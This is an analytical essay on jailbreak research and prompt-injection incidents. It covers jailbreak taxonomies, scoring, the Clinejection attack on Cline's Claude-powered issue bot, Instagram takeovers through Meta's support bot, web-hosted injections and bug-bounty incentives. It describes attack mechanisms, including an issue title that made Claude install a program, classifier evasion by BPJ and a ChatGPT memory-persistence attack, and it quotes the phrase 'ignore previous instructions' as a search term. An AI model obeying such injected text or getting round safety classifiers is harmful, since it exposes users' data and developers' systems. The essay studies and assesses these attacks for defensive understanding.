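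Dabas and colleagues used an automated pipeline to extract the skills behind each attack in 32 papers from a two-year period. Different papers describe the same trick in different words, so the team used sparse dictionary learning to reduce the list to a dictionary of a few hundred basic skills, and language models wrote a readable description of each. A few earlier skills could mostly explain attacks that weren't used to build the dictionary, and the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

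The method works on lists of numbers, so each description first has to become one. Real systems use long lists in which no single number means much, but four numbers are enough for an invented example. Suppose they record how much a jailbreak relies on playing a part, disguising text, claiming authority and being very long. The dictionary has three earlier skills:

role-play = (1, 0, 0, 0)

encoding = (0, 1, 0, 0)

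false authority = (0, 0, 1, 0)

Someone now announces CaptainCipher, in which a pirate captain gives orders in code. Its numbers are (2, 1, 0.1, 0), where the 0.1 is for the modest authority of a pirate captain. Two parts role-play and one part encoding make (2, 1, 0, 0), which is nearly right. Adding a tenth of a part of false authority would make it exactly right, but would take a third skill. To choose between these explanations, the method gives each one a score, and the lowest score wins:

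score = ‖*x* − *Da*‖² + λ × (number of skills used)

Here *x* is the new attack, *D* is the dictionary and *a* is the amount of each skill. The first term adds up the squared differences between the attack and its reconstruction, and λ is the penalty for each skill. If λ is 0.1, the explanation with two skills scores 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21, and the one with three scores 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. The method therefore settles on role-play plus encoding, and CaptainCipher turns out to be almost entirely old. (Many programs penalise the total amount of skill used instead of the number of skills, because that is easier to compute.)

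A second attack hides a disguised request in a very long document, and its numbers are (0, 1, 0, 2). The closest match in the dictionary is one part encoding, which leaves an error of 2² = 4. None of the earlier skills involves length, so the attack's use of length is new.

Building the dictionary uses the same calculation, except that *D* is also unknown. The program searches for a set of skills that explains all the old attacks, using only a few skills for each. Near-duplicate skills tend to merge because keeping both hardly improves the fit.

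Dabas and colleagues also used the skills for defence, training models on many combinations of skills rather than on complete attacks from the papers. These models resisted unseen jailbreaks substantially better, including ones spread over several messages, and still rarely refused harmless requests. Covering more skills was important because adding more training examples alone was not enough.

The training result is better evidence for the hypothesis than the reconstructions are, because it concerns how models behave rather than how someone describes an attack. A model that has learned to resist role-play and encoding in many combinations has a good chance of resisting CaptainCipher, even before anyone invents that attack.

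### Does a good reconstruction show that an attack is old?

The answer depends heavily on how finely people describe skills. In the example, the second attack looked new only because one of the four numbers recorded length. Without that number, the attack would be (0, 1, 0), and encoding would explain it perfectly. If the dictionary had a separate skill for every code, the same jailbreak written in Morse code and in runes would count as new both times. If a language model describes half of all jailbreaks as "uses deceptive framing", that half will look unoriginal.

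The explanations' improvement as the dictionary grew is also unsurprising, because adding entries can't make the best available fit worse. A good check is to measure how well the dictionary reconstructs something that isn't a jailbreak, such as a persuasive advertisement. If it does this just as well, a close fit is weak evidence of where an attack came from.

People who write jailbreak papers read other jailbreak papers, so their attacks are likely to share skills. Overlap among published attacks is therefore weaker evidence about attackers who keep their methods private.

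Even if the reconstruction is right, it works backwards from a finished attack. An attacker has to find the combination first, which can be much harder. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how hard. The team, working with the research organisation FAR.AI, collected 67 techniques, or "primitives", mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. An attack that combines several primitives is a "composite", and once all its details are fixed it is a "variant".

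The 67 primitives produce more than 100 million valid variants, far too many to test. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, put together another 500. They then looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as variants that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, which included biological weapons and cyberattacks.

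Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the expert red-teamer's 500. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. The red-teamer had the same parts as the random search, so the difference came from knowing which ones to combine. That knowledge is a contribution, even though a sparse dictionary might classify all 385 as old.

However, the expert didn't discover new weak points. The ten pairings of these two models with the five areas ranked in nearly the same order by success rate under both methods, with a correlation of 0.93. Random search was also cheap, so finding a new combination that works on Grok is not much of an achievement. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker with their tools could find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

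Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a combination of the same 67 primitives worked on either model, that would be important news for the model's developer. A recombination is more impressive against some models than others, and a dictionary of skills doesn't record which models it works on.

### How many kinds of jailbreak are there?

Several groups have sorted jailbreaks by hand, and the number of categories they use varies widely. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, classifies jailbreaks by how the prompt manipulates the model rather than by the harm it could lead to (MLCommons, 2026). *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes four families, which divide into eight categories and then into 17 mechanisms. The scheme assigns each attack only to its dominant mechanism.

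This rule makes attacks easy to count, but it obscures when an attack combines techniques. CaptainCipher would have to be classified as either role-play or encoding. FAR.AI's scheme would classify it as a composite of the two, which is more useful for judging whether the combination is new.

Even researchers trying to classify jailbreaks have repeatedly given new names to existing techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families and notes what earlier researchers called the same techniques. Three earlier groups called its family of impersonation and fictional scenarios "Cognitive Hacking", "Pretending" and "Virtualization", respectively. For disguised text, it lists "Orthographic Techniques", "Obfuscation" and "Character-Level Encoding".

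*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by two features. The first is how the attacker searches for a prompt that works, with four options, such as writing a single prompt or revising it in response to the model's answers. The second is how the attacker packages the request, with five options, such as a story or a piece of code. The 30 named attacks in the study fall into only 12 of the 20 possible combinations. Seven share the same combination: WordGame, WordGame+, FlipAttack, AIM, PUZZLED and two versions of SATA. All seven use a single prompt with a disguised request that the model has to piece together.

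It would be hard to argue that the seventh of these was the first of its kind. But attacks in the same box can have very different effects. Mousetrap and a version of JAIL-CON are in the same box because both disguise the request and try several candidate prompts. When Fang and colleagues tested them on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time and JAIL-CON never did. A developer who had tested only JAIL-CON and assumed Mousetrap would have similar results would have missed a serious problem.

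A reworded jailbreak may get past a filter that stopped the original, even if it isn't a new type of attack. Timm and colleagues adapted most of the published techniques because they expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts in wide circulation.

Jailbreak taxonomies range from four families to a few hundred skills, so a critic can nearly always find a category that fits a new jailbreak. Calling a jailbreak "just role-play" is informative only if the critic also says how much the attacks in that category have in common.

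### How did weak scoring make jailbreaks look better?

A paper that names a new jailbreak usually reports an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack works. In 2024 these rates were often close to 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that it was "perhaps more common than not" for jailbreak developers to substantially exaggerate how well their attacks work.

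Souly and colleagues wrote that researchers had made their own benchmarks because there was no good common one. If a paper counts an attack as successful whenever the model doesn't refuse, a chatbot that agrees to explain how to build a weapon but then describes something unrelated counts as a success. Their proposed benchmark, StrongREJECT, checks for refusal separately from how specific and convincing the answer is.

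"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" found that earlier scoring methods significantly overstated jailbreak success compared with human judgment, partly because jailbreaks that got around a model's safety training also tended to make it less capable, so its answers were worse.

That finding was about 2024, but scoring is still a problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that the choice of evaluator, the program that judges the responses, can change whether a jailbreak is judged to work. StrongREJECT still performed well on both of the paper's datasets.

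Maple and colleagues compared the MLCommons benchmark's evaluator with human labels and found that it flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower across the benchmark as a whole, though it is unclear by how much. At the rate found on the labelled responses, even perfectly safe models would have had 37.9% of their responses flagged as unsafe, but the measured unsafe rate under attack was only 18.65%.

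Evaluators can also make attacks look weaker than they are. Timm and colleagues used an evaluator that wrongly counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes but missed 23.6% of successful ones, so their counts of successful jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

### What does it mean to reproduce a jailbreak?

Although exaggeration is common, Fang and colleagues mostly got the same results when they reproduced 30 jailbreak attacks and compared the success rates with the published ones. In their system, Jailbreak Foundry, one AI agent reads a jailbreak paper and plans the attack, another writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. This took 28 minutes per attack on average, and 22 of the 30 reproductions had help from the original code.

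On average, the reproduced rate was 0.26 percentage points higher than the published rate, but this average understates the errors because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. One version of SATA went from 68% published to 88% reproduced, a gap of +20 points, while an attack called ISA went from 72% to 56%, a gap of −16. Those two gaps average only +2. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the signs, is 18 points for these two and 5.7 for all 30 reproductions. An average error of 5.7 points is still quite good for experiments with so much randomness.

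The procedure also made the average gap smaller. When a reproduction came out more than 10 points too low, Fang and colleagues had another agent look for mistakes and try to repair the code, but they didn't do this for reproductions that came out too high. For the six attacks that went through this step, the average gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without it, the average over all 30 attacks would have been between −1 and −2 points. That is still small, but 0.26 overstates how closely the reproductions matched.

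Reproducing a result doesn't validate its scoring. Fang and colleagues kept each paper's own definition of success because they wanted to know whether its attack worked as described. If a paper counted every non-refusal as a success, a faithful reproduction would too. The results of Jailbreak Foundry are therefore compatible with Souly and colleagues' complaint about exaggeration.

They are also compatible with Maple and colleagues' failure to reproduce some published success rates. Maple and colleagues used their own definition of success and tested the attacks on other models, some much newer. They note that one study may count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal as a success, while another counts only answers that achieve the harmful aim.

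In a second test, Fang and colleagues tried all 30 attacks with the same harmful requests and used GPT-4o to judge every result. Thirteen of the attacks succeeded at least 70% of the time on six or more of the ten models. Generous scoring therefore probably doesn't explain all of the published successes, although GPT-4o could have made the same mistake about every attack.

### Does shared code mean shared ideas?

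Jailbreak Foundry reports that, on average, 82.5% of the code for each attack was reused and 17.5% was specific to that attack. These figures measure code reuse, so they don't show that the ideas behind jailbreaks are more than four-fifths the same.

The reused code has nothing to do with the idea behind an attack. It consists of 2,014 lines that handle jobs every experiment needs, such as sending messages to a model, saving the answers and keeping logs. Fang and colleagues count all of these lines as part of every attack, so an attack with *n* lines of its own has this share of reused code:

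reused share = 2,014 / (2,014 + *n*)

The share therefore depends only on the length of the attack's own code. DeepInception has 101 lines and a share of 95%, while GTA has 1,385 lines and a share of 59%. A completely original idea written in 101 lines would also get 95%, so a high share doesn't show that an attack's idea is unoriginal.

Fang and colleagues also reproduced five attacks in two ways, once from the paper alone and once with the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code. For GTA, the difference was 48.6 points. They found that the code mainly supplied details missing from the papers, such as prompt layout and when to retry, rather than new mechanisms.

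An attack's originality is harder to judge when much of its success comes from the details, because a taxonomy classifies the idea in the paper. Someone who improves an old attack by fixing its retry logic hasn't invented anything worth naming, but the improved attack could be a much bigger problem for a developer than the original.

### Can an unoriginal jailbreak be severe?

Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks make models less capable, which suggested that even a successful attacker might get poor answers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and two colleagues, all at Anthropic, tested whether this is still true by applying 28 jailbreaks to five of the company's Claude models. Many of the jailbreaks were far from new. Nineteen used ciphers, including Morse code.

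Researchers gave the models multiple-choice biology questions with and without each jailbreak. An attacker would try different ways of asking, so the researchers tried ten and kept the best score. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible before answering. On all five sets of questions, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on average than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

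Stronger models are better at reading ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. An old attack can therefore become more severe as models improve, even if nobody changes the attack.

The loss hasn't disappeared, though Timm and colleagues cite the study as showing that it disappears as models improve. The loss was still larger on questions that require a lot of reasoning than on questions about facts. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average.

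Zhu and colleagues also measured how a jailbreak affects a model's answers separately from whether it gets past the safeguards. Anthropic protects its strongest models with classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, and most of the 28 jailbreaks in the study don't defeat them. The Morse code attack may leave Opus 4.6 fully able to answer and still fail because a classifier blocks it.

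Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) did get past the classifiers. It automatically searches for a string of text that fools the classifier when the attacker puts it before a question. When Zhu and colleagues tried it on 25 harmful biology requests, the classifier let through 92% to 100% of them, depending on the model. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost just 2% in capability.

BPJ used a new search method, but Zhu and colleagues classify it as having the same mechanism as GCG, a 2023 attack that also adds a computer-generated string to the question. Both attacks barely reduced the models' capabilities, but BPJ was the only one of the 28 attacks that combined a small loss with a high rate of evasion on all three protected models. A company that dismissed BPJ as another GCG would have badly underestimated its severity.

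The study's main weakness is that its questions were harmless, so its results apply to dangerous questions only if jailbroken models do about as well on those. It also covers only Claude models. Still, it helps fill a gap in FAR.AI's results. The jailbreaks in the *AI Security Leaderboard* came mostly from public techniques. They got Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to give specific answers about weapons and cyberattacks, but FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were correct. If Grok and Gemini keep as much of their ability under a jailbreak as Opus 4.6 does, many of those answers were probably correct.

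## Does the alarm over named AI attacks match the harm recorded so far?

The public record of what attackers have done with prompt injection is much thinner than the claims about what they could do to AI systems. A jailbroken model that keeps most of its abilities could help someone do a great deal of damage, and an email assistant that obeys strangers could leak a company's secrets. In the best-documented case of prompt injection so far, somebody broke into the release system of a popular coding tool and used it to install a legitimate program on other people's computers.

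### The Cline compromise

Cline is an AI coding tool developed on GitHub, where anyone can open an issue. In December 2025, its developers set up Anthropic's Claude to read new issues and reply to them. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, that Claude could also run commands on the machine that handled the issues. Any GitHub user could therefore try to get Claude to run commands of their choice by opening an issue.

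In *Clinejection* (2026), security researcher Adnan Khan shows how an issue title could be used to give Claude instructions, because each title went straight into its prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message, with an instruction to install a helper program before continuing. Claude installed the program in every test he ran on a copy of Cline's repository.

The machine had few permissions of its own, but it shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. GitHub stores files in this cache to save time, and when the cache exceeds 10 GB, it deletes the files that have gone unused the longest. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until the genuine files were deleted, then put altered ones in their place. The nightly job would load the altered files, giving the attacker the secret tokens for publishing Cline.

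Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times without getting a useful answer. On 9 February he published it as "Clinejection". Cline removed the vulnerable set-up within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong one. On 17 February somebody used the token that was still active to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

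That version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads, though one machine can download a program more than once. According to Rizwan, the attacker changed nothing else in the program and took no user data.

The harm was therefore small, but it could easily have been much larger. Khan had warned that malware could reach millions of developers through Cline's code editor extensions, and the tokens for those extensions were exposed until 9 February. The next day, he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working tokens for one of the extension stores and for the command-line program. If that person had them before Cline replaced them, they could have sent malware to the extensions' users.

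The attacker probably stole the token before the name "Clinejection" was public and used it afterwards. Khan had found signs in Cline's logs that somebody tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and the vulnerable set-up was gone soon after he published. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* also reports that the attacker found Khan's test code before he meant to publish it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that someone exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it, but that gap doesn't show that the attacker got the idea from his disclosure.

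However, the general technique already had a name, "PromptPwnd", which Aikido Security had used for the same mistake in other projects. The Hacker News (2026) presents Clinejection as building on Aikido's work.

There is also some doubt about how the attacker got in. Khan calls the issue bot "the most obvious path" but could not confirm it. The AI Incident Database reproduces a note in which he says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository, so the tampering presumably wasn't his.

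### Stolen Instagram accounts and traps for AI agents

The clearest harm to individuals came from an attack that had no name of its own. In June 2026 Willison wrote about hackers who had taken over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link each account to a new email address. The bot was able to complete the whole account recovery process and did so. Willison thinks this "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection, because the attackers didn't need to trick the bot into ignoring its instructions. There is no reliable count of the victims.

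Other attackers have made attempts with no confirmed success. In December 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 says this is the first such attack it has observed, but it knows of no confirmed case in which one worked on a real ad-checking system.

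Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two more campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers pushed their pages up the search results so that AI agents would be more likely to find them. The attackers plainly wanted money, but the pages are evidence that they tried to get it, not that they succeeded.

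### What do people hide on web pages?

Researchers can search the public web for prompt injections but can't see most people's email. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched pages at 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Two smaller sources brought the total to 15,387 separate injections.

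Only 13 of those injections were meant to steal information. Nine were meant to extract the developer's instructions to the AI, and four were meant to extract other secrets. 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal data or copyrighted work, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by getting any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. One injection could count towards several purposes. The most common template, used 3,504 times, was an instruction to return random numbers.

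Khodayari and colleagues class the random numbers as an attack because they disrupt the AI. A website owner tired of AI companies copying the site might call them self-defence. Either way, a headline about 15,000 prompt injections on the web would be a poor guide to how many criminals are involved.

The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, in four formats, and the models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models that received only the plain text did so 8% of the time. The task was only to write a summary, so these figures don't show how an agent that can make payments would behave. The low rates also partly reflect failures to process the page, because the longer formats often exceeded a model's input limit.

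Google reached a similar view in April 2026 after its own search of the web. It found pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, and a small number of attempts at data theft, which were cruder than the methods researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without a starting number, the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

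Security companies have described much the same material in more alarming terms. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found working examples on live pages in the same week. Unit 42 says that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique and rates a hidden command to delete a database as critical. It rates severity by the attacker's intent because it has little information about which attempts succeed. Google found a similar command to delete all the files on a user's computer and thought it unlikely to work. Both assessments can be accurate, but a reader who sees only the word "critical" will probably assume that data was deleted.

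The web searches could also miss the most dangerous attacks. EchoLeak arrived by email with instructions addressed to a human reader, so searching web pages for "ignore previous instructions" would not have found it. A website can also make an attack harder to spot by showing its instructions only to AI agents, as Ayush Paul did in an attack on Claude that used a series of links to spell out a user's name. A criminal with a working method has good reason to do the same.

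### Why are there so few reports?

The recorded harm may be small because few people have tried these attacks, or because most attempts fail. Willison describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from his AI assistant by emailing it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, a 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 3/6,000, or 0.05%. But they weren't, and one skilled attacker could do better than thousands of curious people. Willison still advises against using an AI system where a successful prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

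All 720 injection attempts failed in a test that Anthropic commissioned of its latest models in Claude Code, its coding agent. Within weeks, the researcher Johann Rehberger announced a way to make Claude Code run malicious code, which he says works 80% of the time. Willison reclassified this attack as a "confused environment attack", so it doesn't contradict the test, but it does show that an agent can resist prompt injection and still be unsafe.

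Victims may also fail to notice. EchoLeak told Copilot never to mention the email that contained the attack, and an employee who saw an ordinary answer would have had no reason to call the security team. Even if the company later discovered that its data had leaked, it would have to trace the leak to the AI assistant and then decide to tell the public. A simple formula shows how much these steps matter:

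expected public reports = successful attacks × chance of detection × chance of identifying the cause × chance of disclosure

As an invented example, suppose that companies detect one in ten successful attacks, identify the cause of half of those, and disclose one in five of the ones they understand. A hundred successful attacks would then produce one public report on average. A single report is therefore compatible with many more attacks, though this calculation doesn't show that they happened.

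The Cline case shows that an early all-clear can be wrong. On 11 February, Cline told Khan that it had replaced every publishing token and found no unauthorised releases. There had been no unauthorised releases by then, but Cline had missed a token, and it found out when somebody used that token six days later. The attacker installed a well-known program under its real name. Someone who wanted to steal passwords would probably have been more discreet.

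Past safety is also a weak guide to future risk because companies keep giving AI agents more access. Rehberger compares this to the Space Shuttle programme before the Challenger disaster, when repeated success made people comfortable ignoring safety rules. He thinks companies are confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison predicted a comparable disaster for coding agents in 2026. By August he had not yet seen one, and he said he hoped he was wrong.

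This argument must have a limit, or no amount of good news could count against it. A large theft of money or a wave of deleted files would be hard to hide, so the lack of such reports is decent evidence that neither has happened on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence that emails have not been quietly copied.

### Why not just ask companies?

Security companies regularly survey other firms to find out how many have suffered an attack on their AI systems. These surveys are weak evidence, partly because security managers can't report attacks that nobody noticed. They may also count incidents that most people wouldn't describe as being attacked, such as an employee jailbreaking the office chatbot, a test by a hired researcher, or an attempt that a filter blocked.

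Mistakes like these matter more when real cases are rare. Suppose that 2% of firms have had data stolen through prompt injection, and all of them know it and say so in a survey. If 10% of the other firms wrongly answer yes, 11.8% of all firms will report a theft, and about five-sixths of those reports will be wrong. If most victims never noticed the theft, the survey could miss them and still overestimate the total.

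Companies that run surveys about AI attacks often sell protection against them, and they choose whom to ask and how to word the questions. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against the attacks that its Unit 42 team reports. But Unit 42 gave the address of the scam page and showed its code, so other researchers could check the evidence, which they can't do with survey answers.

### Is prompt injection overrated?

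A language model on its own only produces text, which can embarrass its owner. More serious harm requires another program to act on that text, and sceptics argue that the real flaw is usually in that program.

Joshua Wright, who breaks into clients' systems to test their security, used to think much the same. In TechTarget's *Prompt injection attacks*, he recalls that Chris Bakke got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. The story spread widely, but Wright was unimpressed because the dealer was never going to honour the offer. A sceptic could add that if the dealer's computers had processed the sale, the fault would have been in an ordering system that accepted any price it received, and the dealer could fix that system without restricting what the chatbot said.

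The same reasoning works well for the Instagram thefts. Meta's bot should not have been able to transfer an account to a stranger, whatever the stranger wrote. It also works when one customer tries to get a chatbot to reveal another customer's records. The developer can give the chatbot only the permissions of the customer it is talking to, so that it cannot access the other customer's records.

Limiting an assistant to the user's own permissions works less well against indirect prompt injection, because the victim of that attack is the user. An assistant that summarises someone's email needs permission to read it, so the attacker can still reach the data they want to steal. The developer can still restrict where the assistant sends data, but that may also remove some of the features people want.

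Wright changed his mind when he saw what companies were connecting to their models. One client was building a chatbot that turned customers' questions into Python code and ran it on the company's server. It reminded him of Vanna.AI, a product that lets people ask questions about a database. The researcher Tong Liu had found that he could take control of the server by typing a question that told Vanna.AI's model to add his own command to the code. EchoLeak then showed that an attacker could send instructions by email without using the chatbot.

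None of these examples involved a known victim, so Wright learned more from them about how severe prompt injection can be than about how often attackers use it. His two opinions are compatible, because a chatbot that can only talk is mostly harmless, but there is reason to worry once companies let its output run as code.

Wright also complains that reported flaws lack CVE numbers, which makes the risk hard to track. Many important cases, including EchoLeak, now have them, but a CVE number doesn't show whether anyone has used the flaw.

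### Does "prompt injection" make the danger sound too small?

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, think the familiar label understates the danger. It suggests something like SQL injection, which mostly threatens one database and which programmers know how to prevent. They prefer "promptware", meaning prompts that behave like malware, and divide an attack into seven stages:

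1. Initial access: the attacker's text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do what it would normally refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the prompt has the model find out what data and tools it can use.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive after the conversation ends.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions later.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other programs or people.
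7. Action on objective: the attacker gets the data, money or control they wanted.

Few attacks need all seven. In a 2024 demonstration called ZombAI, a web page got ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory. The instruction was to keep checking a GitHub page for new commands, so the attacker could change the attack at any time. A company that thought of prompt injection as one bad message might delete the message and leave the saved instruction in place.

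Brodt and colleagues apply the stages to 36 attacks. None of the three from 2023 reached four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. (The total is 22, although the count in the paper's abstract is "at least twenty-one".) They take this as evidence that the threat is more than theoretical.

But most of the 36 are researchers' demonstrations, and the paper's table has columns for the target and each stage but none for victims. The table includes GeminiJack, in which a shared document or calendar invitation could leak a company's data from Google's Gemini Enterprise. It also includes ForcedLeak, in which an attacker could buy an expired web domain that Salesforce's AI agent still trusted for $5 and have customer records sent there. Both flaws were worth fixing, but neither name refers to a known crime. The paper does cite a $47,000 loss from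 an AI agent called Freysa in 2024, but that happened in a public contest to persuade the agent to hand over its money.

The trend shows that researchers have found more elaborate attacks, partly because products now have memory and more tools to abuse, but it isn't evidence that criminals are using these attacks. The count also depends on what qualifies as a stage. Brodt and colleagues count persistence as a stage of EchoLeak because the email stays in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it, a standard that would make most attacks that arrive by email persistent.

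Their practical advice is sounder than their count. Defenders who expect some injections to get through can still stop the attack later, for example by limiting which tools the model can use or having it ask the user before saving anything to memory.

Clinejection fits this advice well, but it also partly supports the sceptics. The attacker probably used prompt injection only to get in, then did the rest with a poisoned cache and a stolen token, which are ordinary software security problems. Cline has since removed the AI bot and stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing tokens. Either change would have blocked the route Khan described, and the second would have worked even if Claude had followed the instructions in the issue title.

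## How do names and novelty claims change disclosure and repair?

Cline left a flaw in its issue bot unfixed for 39 days after Adnan Khan reported it privately, then removed the vulnerable set-up within half an hour of Khan publishing the flaw as "Clinejection". In coordinated disclosure, the company is supposed to repair a privately reported flaw before the public hears about it. A name or a claim of novelty can affect whether the company takes a report seriously, how much it pays the researcher and how soon it repairs the flaw.

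### What do researchers gain by calling a finding new?

Security companies such as Aim Security can win customers with a finding that makes the news. Independent researchers may want a bounty, a payment that a company offers for reports of flaws in its products. Google opened a bounty programme specifically for AI flaws in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Researchers had already earned more than $430,000 from Google for reports about its AI products.

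These programmes rarely pay for flaws that have already been reported or published. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI flaws before the new programme, ruled out payment for issues Google already knew about. Microsoft typically doesn't pay for flaws already known to the wider security community. Researchers therefore have a financial reason to claim that a flaw is new, and companies have a financial reason to dispute the claim.

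Academics need to publish, and a CVE number can make a paper look more important, much as a logo does for a bug. For *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (USENIX Security 2025), Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues reviewed five years of papers from four leading security conferences and found 304 that claimed a total of 1,803 CVE numbers as their own results. Four researchers traced each flaw's outcome, with at least two judging every case independently. For 34% of the numbers, they found no public sign that the software's maintainers had fixed or confirmed the flaw.

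That figure is less bad than it sounds, because 274 of the 614 numbers in that group had records that weren't public yet, and some of those flaws may just have been awaiting repair. Another 101 were in software that nobody seemed to maintain any more. Maintainers had openly disputed only 52, or 2.9% of the full set. Without the unpublished records, the share that maintainers had fixed or confirmed rises to 78%.

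Developers of several programs had rejected three of the ten flaws claimed in one paper before the paper could have been submitted. Organisations that can number flaws in other people's software, such as MITRE, assigned 49 of the 52 disputed numbers, often without checking the flaw. Companies that number flaws in their own products had fixed or confirmed 99% of the flaws they numbered, as expected, since a company that doubts a flaw won't number it. Some researchers complained that companies also refuse numbers to protect their reputations.

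Schloegel and colleagues also surveyed 103 academics and other researchers. More than half wrongly believed that somebody has to verify a flaw before it gets a CVE number, and 68% of those with experience as reviewers said that CVEs improved their impression of a paper. If a paper has four reviewers who think independently, the chance that CVEs will impress at least one of them is:

1 − 0.32⁴ ≈ 99%

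But people don't always behave as they say they do. Before revealing what the survey was about, Schloegel and colleagues showed half the participants an excerpt from an invented abstract that mentioned "several CVEs". The other half saw nearly the same text with "several vulnerabilities" instead. The two groups' ratings of the work's real-world impact did not differ significantly, although groups of about 50 people could easily miss a modest effect. This is close to the missing experiment on bug nicknames, but it tested the mention of CVEs instead of nicknames.

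Papers on attacking AI mentioned an average of 0.05 CVE numbers each, compared with 7.6 for papers on fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd inputs until it crashes. Someone who discovers a jailbreak therefore seldom has a CVE number to cite, which may be one reason so many jailbreaks have names.

Reviewers say they want tests on popular software more than a name or a CVE number. When Schloegel and colleagues asked 102 people how a paper should demonstrate real-world impact, 98 favoured testing popular software, 76 favoured reproducing known bugs, and 45 favoured obtaining CVEs.

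### Which reports do companies accept?

OpenAI treats jailbreaks as a safety problem rather than a security one. It doesn't assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks, hallucinations or ways around its usage rules, and asks people to report them through separate channels (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally won't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number even though it fixed the flaw on its own servers, so a similar flaw in ChatGPT would probably not get one. A difference between the two companies' CVE counts would therefore reflect their policies as much as their products.

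Microsoft's rules for prompt injections depend on who could be harmed. Andrew Paverd of Microsoft (2024) said on a company podcast that it would immediately deal with a prompt injection that could harm other users, but that one that only makes the AI behave slightly differently might not qualify for a bounty. Microsoft still had a similar rule for Copilot in May 2026. PurlJacking, the invented attack that changes only the cheese recommendations its inventor sees, would therefore probably not earn a bounty. At one hacking event, however, Microsoft offered a bonus for prompt injections that it rated important or critical.

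Google's AI bug bounty programme probably excludes attacks that only affect what a model says, and pays for those that make it do something harmful. This would explain why reports about the programme seem to contradict each other. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says it excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two prompt injections that qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other emails a summary of someone's messages to the attacker. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google's engineers admitted the scope of its earlier AI rewards "wasn't always clear".

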